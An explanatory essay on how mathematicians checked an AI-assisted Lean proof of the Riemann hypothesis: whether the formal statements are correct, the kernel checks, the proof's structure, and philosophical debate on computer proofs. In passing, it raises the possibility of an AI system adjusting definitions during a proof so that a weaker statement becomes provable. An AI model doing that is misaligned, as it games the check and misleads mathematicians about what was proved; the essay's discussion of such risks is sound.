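Mathlib's line about ζ is short because the library already contains a definition of ζ. Many conjectures need concepts that Mathlib lacks. The Hodge conjecture, for example, is about which features of a shape given by polynomial equations come from smaller shapes inside it that are also given by polynomial equations. As of Buzzard's November 2026 post on Xena, a draft statement of it in Lean relied on over 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. Among other things, Mathlib had no definition of the cycle class map, which connects the smaller shapes to the features. Anyone checking whether the draft states the Hodge conjecture may have to read thousands of those lines, none of which is part of a proof.

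The same difficulty arises with the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that does have a formal proof. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Doing one after another, or reversing one, always gives a member of the collection. Simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) announced a Lean proof of the classification with about 43.1 million lines. The project's website, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues), gives the theorem in one sentence, which sorts the finite simple groups into cyclic groups of prime order, alternating groups, groups of Lie type and 26 exceptions called "sporadic" groups.

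That sentence is short because it assumes readers know what its terms mean. Each sporadic group needs its own definition, and the largest, the Monster, has more than 10⁵³ members, so nobody can check its definition by listing them. Buzzard found that the file containing the formal statement imports over 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, a library written by AI. About 5,600 of those lines, or 140 pages at 40 lines a page, contain the definitions that determine what the theorem means. He had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

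Among the 290 papers that OpenAI released with Lean code, Xena counts about 38 whose code does not state the main theorem. OpenAI had not said that it did. Some of this code proves intermediate results, and Buzzard has the impression that the company published before all the formalisations were complete. One paper's main theorem is Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960. Its Lean code instead proves Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard considers an impressive result in itself.

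The Lean proof covers only part of this paper's argument, and readers still have to judge the rest as they would any informal proof. An error there is a real risk, since a sign error has already led to the retraction of three papers from the same release that had no Lean code. Readers who hear that the paper "comes with a Lean proof" may wrongly think that a kernel has checked the conjecture.

### Reading the statement and comparing it with the proof

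The most direct test is for experts to read the statement. The Lean and Mathlib communities could certify the Riemann hypothesis within a day partly because specialists in Lean and in number theory had vetted Mathlib's statement before there was a proof. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives the exact Lean statements of the release's five theorems and explains why they are the intended ones. Experts do miss things, as Loeffler's first version shows. Two other mathematicians soon saw the gap in it, but it was a single public sentence, and few people will volunteer to read 5,600 lines as carefully.

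Once people agree on a statement, a program can confirm that a proof proves that statement. Lean users can define their own names and notation, so the same text can mean different things in different files, and comparing the text is not enough. The usual solution is to put the statement in a separate short file, with `sorry` in place of the proof, and to run a tool like the comparator on this file and the finished proof. In 2025 Rute recommended a similar tool, SafeVerify, but he was less sure what the standard should be for checking the statement itself.

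For the Riemann hypothesis, the separate file imported only Mathlib, and two independent tools found that its statement was exactly the one that Alpöge's library proves. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 8,322 Mathlib files used in the build matched the official ones byte for byte. This rules out that somebody had changed the meaning of `riemannZeta` in a private copy. The comparison wouldn't reveal a bad definition in the official library, and Klowden and Tao note that an attacker could in theory plant one there.

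The separate file for all five theorems is about twenty lines long, but it depends on tens of thousands of other definitions and theorems. One tool Sutherland ran accepted 51,692 items for the statements alone, compared with 1,468,418 for the full proof. People can get by with reading the twenty lines because others spent years reviewing the material they depend on. Even so, a statement can change when the library does. According to Artificial Wasteland, the original proof and a shorter version released five days later use different versions of Mathlib. Sutherland found that some lower-level definitions differed and said he had not formally checked whether the two versions were equivalent.

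### Proving theorems about the definitions

Mathematicians can also test a definition by proving results that should hold for it, which Lean users often call sanity lemmas. Mathlib's *Definition of the Riemann zeta function* includes proofs that ζ(0) = −½ and that ζ is 0 at the negative even numbers. Either proof would have failed if the definition gave the wrong value there, but a few correct values don't show that the definition is right everywhere.

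Two of Mathlib's other results come much closer to doing that. One is that `riemannZeta` equals the usual infinite sum when the real part of s is greater than 1, and the other is that it is differentiable everywhere except at 1. Only one function on the complex numbers without 1 has both properties, so these theorems fix every value of `riemannZeta` except the one at 1, which the clause s ≠ 1 excludes from the Riemann hypothesis. A reader who understands the two theorems can therefore skip the construction of ζ, which takes several thousand lines of Fourier analysis and related theory.

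Another approach is to state the conjecture in a second way. Loeffler and Stoll mention an earlier Lean version of the Riemann hypothesis by Gomes and Kontorovich, based on the alternating sum 1 − 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ − …. This sum converges whenever the real part of s is positive, so no extension of ζ is needed to cover the region where the disputed zeros could be. Loeffler and Stoll had not tried to prove that the two versions are equivalent. Such a proof would be good evidence that both state the conjecture correctly, because two independent attempts are unlikely to contain matching mistakes.

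Definitions also get tested when people use them to prove known theorems. Loeffler and Stoll used their L-functions to prove Dirichlet's theorem, which implies, for example, that infinitely many primes end in 7. Another team built on their work to prove the prime number theorem, which gives the approximate number of primes up to a given size. A seriously wrong definition of ζ would probably have blocked these proofs. But neither theorem concerns the value of ζ at 1, so proving them would not necessarily have exposed the gap in Loeffler's first statement.

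*A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (Höhn, 2026) constructs fifteen of the sporadic groups and eight infinite families, then proves how many members each group has and that it is simple. These are demanding tests, because most wrong constructions would give a group of the wrong size or one that is not simple. Two of the infinite families contain different groups of equal size, so Höhn tells them apart by counting kinds of involution, a transformation that undoes itself when repeated. These results would test the definitions behind Axiom's theorem only if somebody also proved that the two projects define the same groups.

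Buzzard writes on Xena that "by far the strongest evidence" that Axiom's code states the classification correctly is that the code also proves it. If the definition of a sporadic group described some other group by mistake, the real one would probably be missing from the list. The formal theorem would then be false, and no correct proof of it could exist. The statement depends on many intricate definitions, and most accidental errors in them would have made the theorem unprovable.

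The argument does not cover errors that make the statement too weak. If a definition of one family were so loose that every simple group satisfied it, the theorem would be true but nearly worthless. The list could also contain an extra group that is not simple, and "every finite simple group is on the list" would still be true. The length of Axiom's proof is some evidence against the first error, since a trivial theorem shouldn't need 43.1 million lines that follow the original proof. This evidence would be weaker if an AI system could adjust the definitions while it worked on the proof. It is also weaker for a new theorem. Mathematicians already accepted the classification, so they expected a correct statement of it to be provable. If an open conjecture turns out to be surprisingly easy to prove, a mistake in the statement is one of the first explanations to consider.

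### What people still have to understand

In *Asking the Right Question*, a short essay on overseeing AI, Miranda (2026) proposes that the verifier check the answer while a human checks the question. The human then has to understand the statement, the definitions and the assumptions, which Miranda calls "a much smaller object" than the proof. Fermat's Last Theorem fits this description well. The formal proof that Buzzard compiled has 13 million lines, while the statement takes two lines and a schoolchild can understand it. The Hodge conjecture fits less well, because it takes years of specialised study to tell whether its 10,000 lines of definitions capture the right concepts.

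Understanding what a theorem says is different from knowing why it is true. A number theorist can explain every clause of Mathlib's Riemann hypothesis, including the odd one about s = 1, without knowing why the zeros lie where they do. Mathematicians don't need to read the 17 million lines of proof to know what they establish, but somebody does need to read the 5,600 lines of statement and definitions behind the classification of finite simple groups, or prove theorems that make most of that reading unnecessary, as Mathlib's developers did for ζ. Otherwise, mathematicians may be somewhat unsure which theorem Axiom has proved, even though they can be sure it has proved one.

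## What did mathematicians know once the Riemann hypothesis had been checked?

With the Riemann hypothesis, there was little doubt about which theorem the code proved. By 21 November 2026 mathematicians could also be confident that the theorem was true, but nobody could explain the whole proof to them. Over the next two weeks they learned a good deal about how the proof works, though mostly about its easier half.

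### What the zeros have to do with the primes

The function ζ starts out as a sum over all the whole numbers, so its link with the primes isn't obvious. Dunn (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn*, explains it with a formula of Leonhard Euler's:

1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + … = 1/(1 − 1/2ˢ) × 1/(1 − 1/3ˢ) × 1/(1 − 1/5ˢ) × …

The right-hand side has one factor for each prime. The factor for 2 accounts for 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the factor for 3 accounts for 1, 3, 9 and so on. Multiplying these two gives every number built from 2s and 3s exactly once. Since every whole number is a product of primes in only one way, multiplying all the factors gives every whole number exactly once.

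Primes become rarer as numbers grow. Near a large number x, about one number in log x is prime, where log is the natural logarithm. Adding up these chances predicts about 78,628 primes below a million, and there are 78,498. The zeros of ζ determine how far off such predictions can be. Each zero adds a wave to the error, and its height grows roughly like x raised to the power of the zero's real part. If all the nontrivial zeros have real part ½, the error is never much larger than √x. If one had real part 0.9, the error for hundred-digit numbers could have about 90 digits instead of about 50.

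Riemann called the hypothesis "sehr wahrscheinlich" (very probable) in a memoir of 1859. According to an August 2026 paper whose listed author is Claude, Anthropic's AI, he did not pursue a proof because he didn't need one for his immediate purpose. Mathematicians later came to need a proof, and Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, says that thousands of published results assume the hypothesis.

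### Seventeen million lines and no paper

Few people expected a proof soon. In August, Howlett reported in *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* that Claude had made significant progress on a related problem but could not win the $1 million prize for the hypothesis itself. A week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a proof around 2035, according to a comment Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

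On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, posted a four-page note and an archive of Lean code. Maier reports that volunteers who unpacked the archive found 175,187 files, about 17 million lines with no comments, and around 819,000 theorems and lemmas. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, writes that this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written by hand.

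Alpöge did not publish a paper. He wrote that a prose version drafted with Claude had passed 250,000 pages, and that it would be "obviously inappropriate" to post such an "unreadable travesty". He also admitted that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument and promised to write it up properly.

Three days later he said that the 250,000 pages had been a joke. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes his reason for trying to make the document as long as possible: "I figured I can't produce anything readable anyway". Its real length was 60,000 pages. Only the prose was a joke, and the 17 million lines of Lean were real. Imperatrice (2026), in *« C'était une blague »*, reports that he called his code full of rubbish but stood by the proof.

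His reason for withholding the prose mostly still holds despite this admission, since someone who read a hundred pages a day would still need 600 days to finish 60,000. But the episode shows that the length of a machine-written proof can be a poor guide to how hard the theorem is. The mathematician Thomas Bloom had said that the 250,000 pages surprised him more than the claim did.

### The checks of 20 and 21 November

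Andrew Sutherland, a number theorist at MIT, published his results as they came in. Sutherland found that the archive's five theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. On the day of the release he completed these checks, in which a module is one Lean file:

| Finished (UTC) | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 16:43 | Compile all 175,187 modules | No errors |
| about 18:17 | Run every module through Lean's kernel again | All accepted |
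| 19:05 | Run nanoda on the exported proof | Accepted after 28 minutes |
| 21:19 | Run con-leche on the exported proof | Accepted after 3 minutes |
| 21:19 | Compare the five theorems with the separate file of statements | All five match |
| about 21:55 | Run Lean4Lean on every module | All accepted |

The exported proof is a file of about 62 gigabytes that contains only proof terms, so checking it does not involve running Alpöge's code. No program rejected any step of the proof, but there were a few problems. Five modules exceeded Lean4Lean's default limit on the number of steps and passed once Sutherland raised it. The copies of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean could not check the proof because they did not support one kind of definition in it. A newer version of con-leche supported it.

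On 21 November, at 13:55 UTC, the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in the proof. They applied the four tests that Buzzard had published on Xena nine days earlier, and the proof passed all of them. By then dozens of people had compiled the archive and obtained the same exported file. The mathematician Kit Yates points out in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) that checking a major proof usually takes months.

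The certificate lists Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the exported file, but according to Maier, that kernel's runs on the full file had not yet produced a verdict on the morning of 22 November. The discrepancy matters little, since the same kernel had already accepted all 175,187 modules individually, and other kernels had accepted the whole file. Sutherland told Scientific American that the chance of anything "fishy" was "approximately zero".

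He ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and so did Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo who repeated them. The agent started programs and recorded their output. It was not asked for its opinion of the proof, which would have been a problem because it is an Anthropic product. Rubinstein published his scripts so that anyone could run the checks without it.

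### From a sum over primes to the zeros

Mathematicians also began the slow work of looking for the argument in the code. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* is an interactive map of all the modules, meant to show which area of mathematics each one belongs to. Its automatic classifier agreed only about half the time with a language model that read the same modules.

An illustrated atlas, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), gives a much clearer picture. It divides the proof into fourteen components and links them to 107 definitions and theorems in the code. The proof starts from a sum over primes and shows that the sum can't rise too high. It follows that ζ has no zeros with real part greater than ½, and a symmetry of ζ then rules out nontrivial zeros with real part less than ½.

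The sum runs over every prime p up to a chosen number y and every power of p up to y. Each such prime or power n contributes log p multiplied by the weight y/n − 1. The total should be close to y log y − (1 + γ)y, where γ is about 0.577, and G(y) is the actual total minus this expected total. For y = 10, the numbers 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9 contribute 9.11 and the expected total is 7.25, so G(10) is 1.86. For y = 10 million, the expected total is about 145 million, and the Riemann hypothesis implies that the actual total is within 150 of it.

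The hard part of the proof shows that, for any small positive number ε, such differences are at most x^(½ + 9ε) at x. This upper bound holds throughout certain intervals, each running from some Y to Y^(3/2). An interval that starts at 10,000, for example, ends at 1,000,000. There are such intervals arbitrarily far out. Strictly speaking, the bound is for a combination of several sums like G, added with positive weights.

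If ζ had a zero with real part 0.6, the zero would add a wave to G whose height grew like x^0.6. With ε = 0.005, the ceiling is x^0.545, and the wave would eventually rise above it. The proof also has to show that other waves don't always cancel this one at its peaks. Roughly speaking, they can't because the waves average out to zero. If G never rises far above its usual level, it can't spend much time far below it either, so it can't contain a large wave. The proof makes this precise with the Mellin transform, a tool from calculus that turns each wave into a point where another function becomes infinite. The same argument with smaller values of ε rules out real parts such as 0.51 or 0.5001, so no zero has a real part greater than ½.

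By symmetry, the nontrivial zeros come in pairs, s and 1 − s. A zero with real part 0.4 would have a partner with real part 0.6, but there are no zeros with real part greater than ½. Every nontrivial zero therefore has real part exactly ½.

The difficulty is in the ceiling, and the atlas treats everything after it as well understood. Its makers also had Lean check that later part separately, with the ceiling as an explicit assumption, and two kernels accepted it. A number theorist can therefore follow the route from the ceiling to the Riemann hypothesis without reading most of the archive.

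### Where the ceiling comes from

Maier explains that the argument for it developed from Sergei Stepanov's method, which proved an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis for curves over finite number systems. The method uses polynomials that vanish many times at the same point. For example, (x − 3)² vanishes twice at 3, because the factor x − 3 occurs twice. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats. If someone can build one that vanishes ten times at every solution of an equation, the equation has at most ten solutions. Like the ceiling on G, this is an upper limit and doesn't provide a lower one.

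Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to these repeated zeros. Alpöge, quoted by Mowshowitz, says that finding one would be "something like differentiating whole numbers". He combined two ideas in a simpler setting and found the right analogous situation for the real problem. Claude then suggested a long chain of theta lifts. A theta lift turns one highly symmetric function into another with a different kind of symmetry, and each lift in the chain corresponds to one more repetition. For a sum over the numbers up to X, the chain has about √X lifts, so a sum up to a million needs roughly a thousand.

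Deriving an upper bound from that chain takes much other mathematics, including Galois representations, which describe the symmetries of the solutions of equations. Few people are expert in all of it. Alpöge wrote that he did not know one of the main subjects, automorphic forms on higher-rank groups, well, and that for some steps he was only paraphrasing Claude's summaries.

Commentators differ on how new the ideas are. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador recalls that the mathematician Terence Tao said in March that such a problem would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas. Zador, who says he is not a mathematician, writes that no new kind of mathematics is apparent so far, and likens Claude's approach to the brute-force search the computer Deep Blue used to beat Garry Kasparov at chess. The comparison seems premature. Using theta lifts in place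 of repeated zeros looks rather like the new connection Tao had in mind, and the Lean and Mathlib communities wrote of "new ideas" in the proof. The enormous length of the code, which did suggest brute force, turned out to be avoidable.

### The same theorems in 76,000 lines

On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same five theorems. It has 794 modules and about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original. Rubinstein checked it the next day and found that it compiled, used only the three standard axioms, and proved exactly the intended statements. Within five hours, all six kernels he ran had accepted it, including the two versions of Lean's own kernel that had been slow on the original. Anyone worried about those unfinished runs could now rely on the shorter proof.

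Alpöge had predicted that others would massively simplify the argument, "likely immediately". The new version is easier to store and check, but it may not be easier to understand, because a program can shorten a proof by removing repetition while keeping every idea. Sernau also posted an edition meant for readers, which has about 300,000 lines, four times as many as the compact edition. At 40 lines a page, it would fill about 7,500 pages.

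### Between 21 November and early December

On the day of the certificate, mathematicians knew that the hypothesis was true and had a rough outline of the proof. Loupia (2026) wrote in *Claude aide un chercheur à proposer une preuve de l'hypothèse de Riemann* that several specialists had run the proof through a checker without finding an error, but that none had yet understood it. A day later, Maier reported that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain it from beginning to end.

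Rubinstein had already started on an explanation. On 21 November he posted a 164-page working guide, written with Claude and two other AI systems, and the next day he replaced it with a 265-page version. It covers only ζ and is meant to read like ordinary number theory. The guide deduces the Riemann hypothesis from a "main inequality", an upper bound on a weighted sum over prime powers, together with two estimates that it proves from published theorems. It reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses in classical language, none of which it proves outright.

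The guide therefore proves that the Riemann hypothesis is true if thirteen other statements are. The Lean archive establishes more, because it assumes only the standard axioms. But number theorists can see from the guide what remains to be explained, in terms they already know. The guide also works through the simplest case in full and lists the published results that the Lean code uses. Its gaps are in the upper bound, where the atlas also places the difficulty.

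The latest attempt, a text that a Google employee wrote with Gemini and posted online, is much shorter and sets out the proof in conventional mathematical language in 43 pages. When Lausson (2026) described it on 30 November in *De 17 millions de lignes de code à 43 pages*, no mathematician had reviewed it. It may be short because it presents the argument far more economically or because it skips the hardest steps, and its length alone doesn't show which. The kernels' acceptance of the Lean proof doesn't establish that a prose account of it is correct, so somebody has to check the 43 pages by reading them.

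Many people wanted to understand the proof. On 1 December, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne talk about it, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

By then mathematicians had two checked proofs of the same theorems, a clear account of how the ceiling implies the hypothesis, and drafts that broke the ceiling into smaller claims. They still had no reviewed explanation of why a chain of √X theta lifts produces the ceiling, and they didn't know how much of the machinery the proof needs. Alpöge had bet that most of it would turn out to be unnecessary. He also expected the method to prove the extended Riemann hypothesis, the version for Dedekind zeta functions. To try this, mathematicians would first have to work out which of Rubinstein's thirteen hypotheses still hold for those functions,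 and to do that they would need to know why the hypotheses hold for ζ.

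## What kind of reason does a computer's check give for believing a theorem?

Most mathematicians who came to believe the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 did so because several programs had accepted a proof, not because they had followed one themselves. That is a good reason, but it isn't obvious whether it counts as mathematical reasoning that a machine did on their behalf or is closer to empirical evidence, like a thermometer reading. Philosophers have argued about this since the 1970s, when the theorem in question was the four colour theorem, which is about colouring maps.

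### A proof with a month of computing in it

Wilson (2016), in *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem*, dates the problem to 1852, when a student asked the London mathematician Augustus De Morgan whether four colours are enough for any map. Countries that share a border must have different colours, but those that meet only at a corner can be the same colour.

In their 1976 proof, Appel and Haken supposed that some map needs five colours, and considered one with as few countries as possible. They listed configurations, or arrangements of neighbouring countries, and showed that this map would have to contain at least one of them. They then showed that it couldn't contain any, so no map needs five colours.

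The easiest arrangement to rule out is a country with exactly three neighbours. Merging it into one of them gives a map with one country fewer, so four colours are enough for the new map. When the country is restored, its neighbours use at most three colours, which leaves a fourth for it, so the original map didn't need five colours after all.

Anyone can check that in a minute, but Appel and Haken's configurations were much more complicated. Counts vary, but Duede and Davey, in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, give 1,834 and say that the computer needed over a month to deal with them. Other mathematicians later reduced the number to 633, but nobody has found a proof that people can check without a computer.

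People checked by hand that the list was complete, in an argument that ran to over 400 pages of microfiche. In 1981 a master's student, Ulrich Schmidt, reported a significant error in this hand-checked part after going through about 40% of it. The error started rumours about the computer proof, and Appel and Haken later corrected it.

### Tymoczko's argument

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that the four-colour theorem had changed what mathematicians mean by a proof. De Toffoli (2020), in *Groundwork for a Fallibilist Account of Mathematics*, lists the three features that he thought proofs had always had: they were convincing, formalisable and surveyable. A proof is surveyable if a person can look it over and check it as a whole. His argument goes roughly like this:

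1. Nobody can survey the proof of the four-colour theorem, because nobody can work through the computer's part by hand.
2. People who believe the theorem therefore have to assume that carefully written computer programs reliably give true results.
3. Only experience with computers can support that assumption.
4. Knowledge that depends on an assumption of this kind is empirical, which means that it rests on observation.
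5. Knowledge of the four-colour theorem is therefore empirical.

Tymoczko accepted that the theorem was true and that people knew it, but he denied that they knew it a priori, that is, by reasoning alone. He saw the proof as a traditional one with a gap that a well-designed experiment filled.

This was a radical conclusion, because mathematicians don't usually establish theorems by observation, for example by measuring triangles to check Pythagoras's theorem. It also means that evidence about a machine could undermine a theorem. Tymoczko asked what mathematicians would do if a supercomputer reported a proof, too long for anyone to follow, that ordinary arithmetic contradicts itself. They would probably suspect the computer. When Lean accepted a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture in July 2026, people looked for a bug and found one. But this doesn't prove Tymoczko right, because a mathematician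 who derives an absurd result by hand also looks for a mistake.

### Memory, paper and colleagues

An obvious reply is that people have always relied on fallible aids. A reader on page 30 of a proof remembers checking a lemma on page 3 and doesn't check it again. Someone doing a long multiplication relies on the written digits staying the same. If relying on such aids makes knowledge empirical, most mathematical knowledge was empirical long before 1976.

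Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker accepted that conclusion in 1980. They agreed with Tymoczko that knowledge of the four-colour theorem was empirical, but thought this was nothing new. So the comparison with memory and paper doesn't refute Tymoczko unless someone can explain why relying on memory leaves knowledge a priori.

In the 1990s, Tyler Burge offered an explanation that distinguishes what a belief is based on from what a person needs in order to hold it. Memory keeps a lemma available, but the reason for believing the lemma is its proof. As Duede and Davey point out, if memory were part of the reason, mathematical papers would have to be full of claims about their authors' memories. Burge also thought that people may rely on memory without testing it first, as long as they have no reason to doubt it. He called this kind of right to believe something an "entitlement", according to Notre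 Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of his essays, *Cognition through Understanding*. A person can have an entitlement without being able to give reasons for the belief.

Burge applied the same idea to computers. Appel and Haken's program went through the cases as they would have done, only faster and without getting tired. Unlike a thermometer, it did their reasoning for them. They were therefore entitled to accept its output without first proving that the machine was working, as long as they had no reason to think it had gone wrong.

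The analogy with memory is imperfect because people usually remember something they once worked out, whereas nobody had worked out most of the cases the computer checked. Learning a result from a colleague is a closer comparison. Burge thought that hearing or reading the colleague's words only passes the result on, as memory does. Malmgren's *Is There A Priori Knowledge by Testimony?* questions this analogy between testimony and memory.

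Part of the dispute is about the term "a priori". On Burge's account, an engineer's report of a faulty chip can overturn a priori knowledge, and readers who expect such knowledge to be immune to these reports may feel that he is using the term for something else. But there is also a real difference between a computation and an experiment. *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability* (Easwaran 2008) describes a way to use DNA to look for a route that visits every point in a network exactly once. A researcher encodes the points and connections as strands of DNA, mixes many copies and sees what forms. The process is chemical, so there are no intermediate inferences to check. A program that proves theorems, by contrast, usually goes through a series of statements, each of which should follow from earlier ones.

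### Opaque authors and transparent checkers

Duede and Davey accept Burge's argument and ask whether it extends to AI. They call a computation "mathematically transparent" if its users can in principle say at any moment what the computer is doing, and recognise it as something they might have done themselves. The program Appel and Haken used was transparent to them, but a trained neural network generally isn't transparent to anyone. Even its designers, who know how they trained it, usually can't say what procedure it follows to answer a question.

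Suppose a neural network has learned from examples to tell whether a map can be coloured with four colours. It has never made a mistake, and it now accepts every one of Appel and Haken's cases. Duede and Davey say this would be strong evidence for the four-colour theorem, but only of the kind that a good track record provides. They would say the same about Burge's example of a human genius whose explanations nobody can follow.

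An opaque system can still produce something that people can check. In 2023 researchers used a language model to find 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid, three points wide in each direction, with no three of the 512 in a line (including lines that wrap around the edges). The previous record was 496. Duede and Davey say that a mathematician can easily check this result. This slightly overstates how easy it is, because any two points determine the third point on their line, so a direct check has to cover 130,816 pairs. At ten pairs a minute, that would take about 218 hours. Most people would write a short program instead, which suggests that there is no sharp boundary between what people can check and what they need a computer for.

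Suppose an AI system produces a proof that is far too long for anyone to read. If the proof is in a formal language, a transparent program can check it. At any moment its user could say, for example, "the computer is now checking inference 15435" and name the rule of logic that the step uses. Duede and Davey conclude that the user then knows a priori that a correct proof exists, and therefore that the theorem is true. This knowledge comes from the checker, whose workings people understand, and not from the AI. If the AI only announced that it had a proof, its users could rely only on its track record.

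On this account, mathematicians could know the Riemann hypothesis a priori on 21 November without knowing how Claude had found the proof. They had to do less mathematics themselves than Appel and Haken, who had to show that their cases covered every map. The kernels checked the whole argument for the Riemann hypothesis, and people only had to judge whether the formal statement correctly expressed it.

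### Does the argument work for real proof checkers?

In 2005, Georges Gonthier and Benjamin Werner wrote a formal proof of the four-colour theorem for the proof assistant Coq. The computer scientist John McCarthy had asked for something similar in a *Letter to Mathematical Intelligencer* (1986). He argued that Appel and Haken's proof could be made more convincing by using the computer more, "not less", and proving that the program was correct. After 2005, people who believed the theorem had a stronger reason to, because they had to trust only Coq's kernel instead of Appel and Haken's special programs. Whether that reason also became a priori depends on how transparent the kernel is, and to whom.

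Appel and Haken understood their program because they had designed it. Most mathematicians who believe the Riemann hypothesis have never read any kernel code, so they depend on people who have. The argument gives a priori knowledge to a small group of developers, and everyone else must learn the result from them. If testimony can't pass on a priori knowledge, very few people know the Riemann hypothesis a priori.

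It matters much less that Claude wrote one of the kernels, con-leche. A program is transparent if people can read it and understand what it does, no matter who wrote it, but somebody does have to read it.

Known bugs create a more serious difficulty. On Burge's view, people may rely on a computer until they have a reason to doubt it. Lean's users have had such a reason since July 2026, when its kernel accepted the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. To rely on Lean again, they had to learn that its developers had fixed the bug, or that other kernels agreed with it, and they could learn this only by observation.

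A defender of Burge could answer that removing a doubt about a checker is different from supplying a reason to believe the theorem. Someone recovering from concussion may need a doctor's test before they trust their memory again, but the test isn't their reason for believing a lemma they remember proving. This seems right, so the proof remains the reason for believing the theorem. But much of Tymoczko's conclusion still stands, because for anyone who knows about the bugs, reasonable confidence in the Riemann hypothesis depends partly on facts about software that nobody could discover by pure reasoning.

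### Can 17 million lines convince an expert?

Mathematicians care about more than the chance of error, because they refuse to call some arguments proofs even though those arguments are more reliable than many long published proofs. The philosopher Don Fallis drew attention to an example, the Miller–Rabin test, which is a quick way to check whether a large number n is prime. The user picks numbers below n at random and does a short calculation with each. If n is prime, it passes every time. If n isn't prime, it fails for at least three quarters of the numbers below it. The chance that a number that isn't prime passes with all ten of ten random picks is therefore at most 1 in 4¹⁰, or about one in a million.

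Easwaran suggests that the test lacks what he calls transferability. A proof is transferable if an expert can become convinced of the theorem just by considering the steps, without trusting the author. The test doesn't meet this requirement because its result is evidence only if the numbers it uses are chosen at random, which readers can't check. For example, 25 isn't prime, but the test fails to detect this with four of the numbers below it, 1, 7, 18 and 24. An author could pick 7, 18 and 24 on purpose and truthfully report that 25 passed with all three. The calculations would be correct but worthless as evidence.

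Jackson (2009) argues in *Randomized Arguments are Transferable* that the random tests are transferable too, on any suitable definition. Fallis replies in *Probabilistic proofs and the collective epistemic goals of mathematicians* that transferability doesn't explain why mathematicians reject such tests completely. The idea is still useful when applied to the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

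Easwaran writes that in a transferable proof "nothing about the method by which the propositions were generated is essential". The Lean archive meets this condition very well, because a reader doesn't need to trust Alpöge, Claude or Anthropic. But a transferable proof also requires steps that convince an expert who considers them, and nobody can consider all of these. Reading 17 million lines at one line a second would take 197 days without a break, and the reader would have forgotten most of them by the end.

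Reading a sample wouldn't help much either. Sutherland's check of the full proof covered about 1.47 million definitions and theorems. If exactly one of them were faulty, an expert who inspected 1,000 at random would have a 0.07% chance of finding it.

Easwaran treats computer proofs as borderline cases. Readers can examine the program, run it themselves and check any part of the reasoning, but they still rely on a computer for the whole. The same goes for the Lean proof. In practice, its text can convince an expert only together with a checker. The archive means readers don't have to trust the author, which was the point of transferability, but they do have to trust the checker.

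De Toffoli proposes a different requirement, shareability. An argument is shareable if it can be presented in a way that would let suitably trained people grasp its content and see why it appears to be correct. No single person has to grasp all of it, so a group can divide up a long proof. Her example is the classification of finite simple groups.

Proofs can be more or less shareable, and the shorter version of the Riemann proof is much more shareable than the original archive. If 1,000 mathematicians divided up the original, each would have to read 17,000 lines, or 425 pages at 40 lines a page. If 100 mathematicians divided up the 76,000-line version, each would have to read only 19 pages. They would still have to turn the Lean code into ideas, which is harder than reading it.

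De Toffoli (2024), in *Proofs for a Price*, says that a valid argument with as many steps as there are atoms in the universe would not be a proof, because people couldn't share it. By her standard, it was debatable whether the original 17 million lines were a proof. This is partly a question of terminology, since the lines established the theorem either way. But whether people can share an argument also affects how they can find and correct mistakes in it.

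De Toffoli imagines a mathematician, Gianna, who has an extremely reliable way of arriving at mathematical beliefs but can't explain it to anyone, including herself. When Gianna is wrong, nobody can find out where she went wrong. The same would be true of an AI that only announced theorems. A formal proof, even a very long one, consists of particular steps, so people can find where it goes wrong. This is how they traced the error in the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture to a bug.

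### Referees and reputations

It is fairer to compare a kernel with human readers, who sometimes miss errors, than with a perfect reader. Journals normally ask a few experts to referee a proof, and other mathematicians then rely on the result. In 1910 Max Dehn published an argument for an important lemma about three-dimensional spaces. Other mathematicians used the lemma to prove many further results before Hellmuth Kneser found a significant gap in the argument in 1929, and there was no correct proof until 1957. In 2013 Vladimir Voevodsky, a Fields medalist, discovered that a result he had published more than ten years earlier was false.

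Sometimes nobody reads the proof carefully. De Toffoli reports that Scholze turned to Lean's users for help after finding that the mathematicians he asked had not gone through the details of a theorem on which his whole theory depended. He feared that only he and his co-author, Dustin Clausen, had ever read the proof closely, and that this might still be true after refereeing.

Most people believe a theorem on even less evidence. The computer scientist Richard Lipton writes in *the four color theorem* (2009) that he tends to believe Appel and Haken's proof but has no first-hand knowledge of it. He knew Appel's son, who had helped with the programming, and he liked Haken's habit of giving earlier mathematicians 80% of the credit, writing that "Someone like that deserves to be right." Mathematicians often have to judge a result by what they know of the people behind it, even though modesty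 doesn't guarantee correct code.

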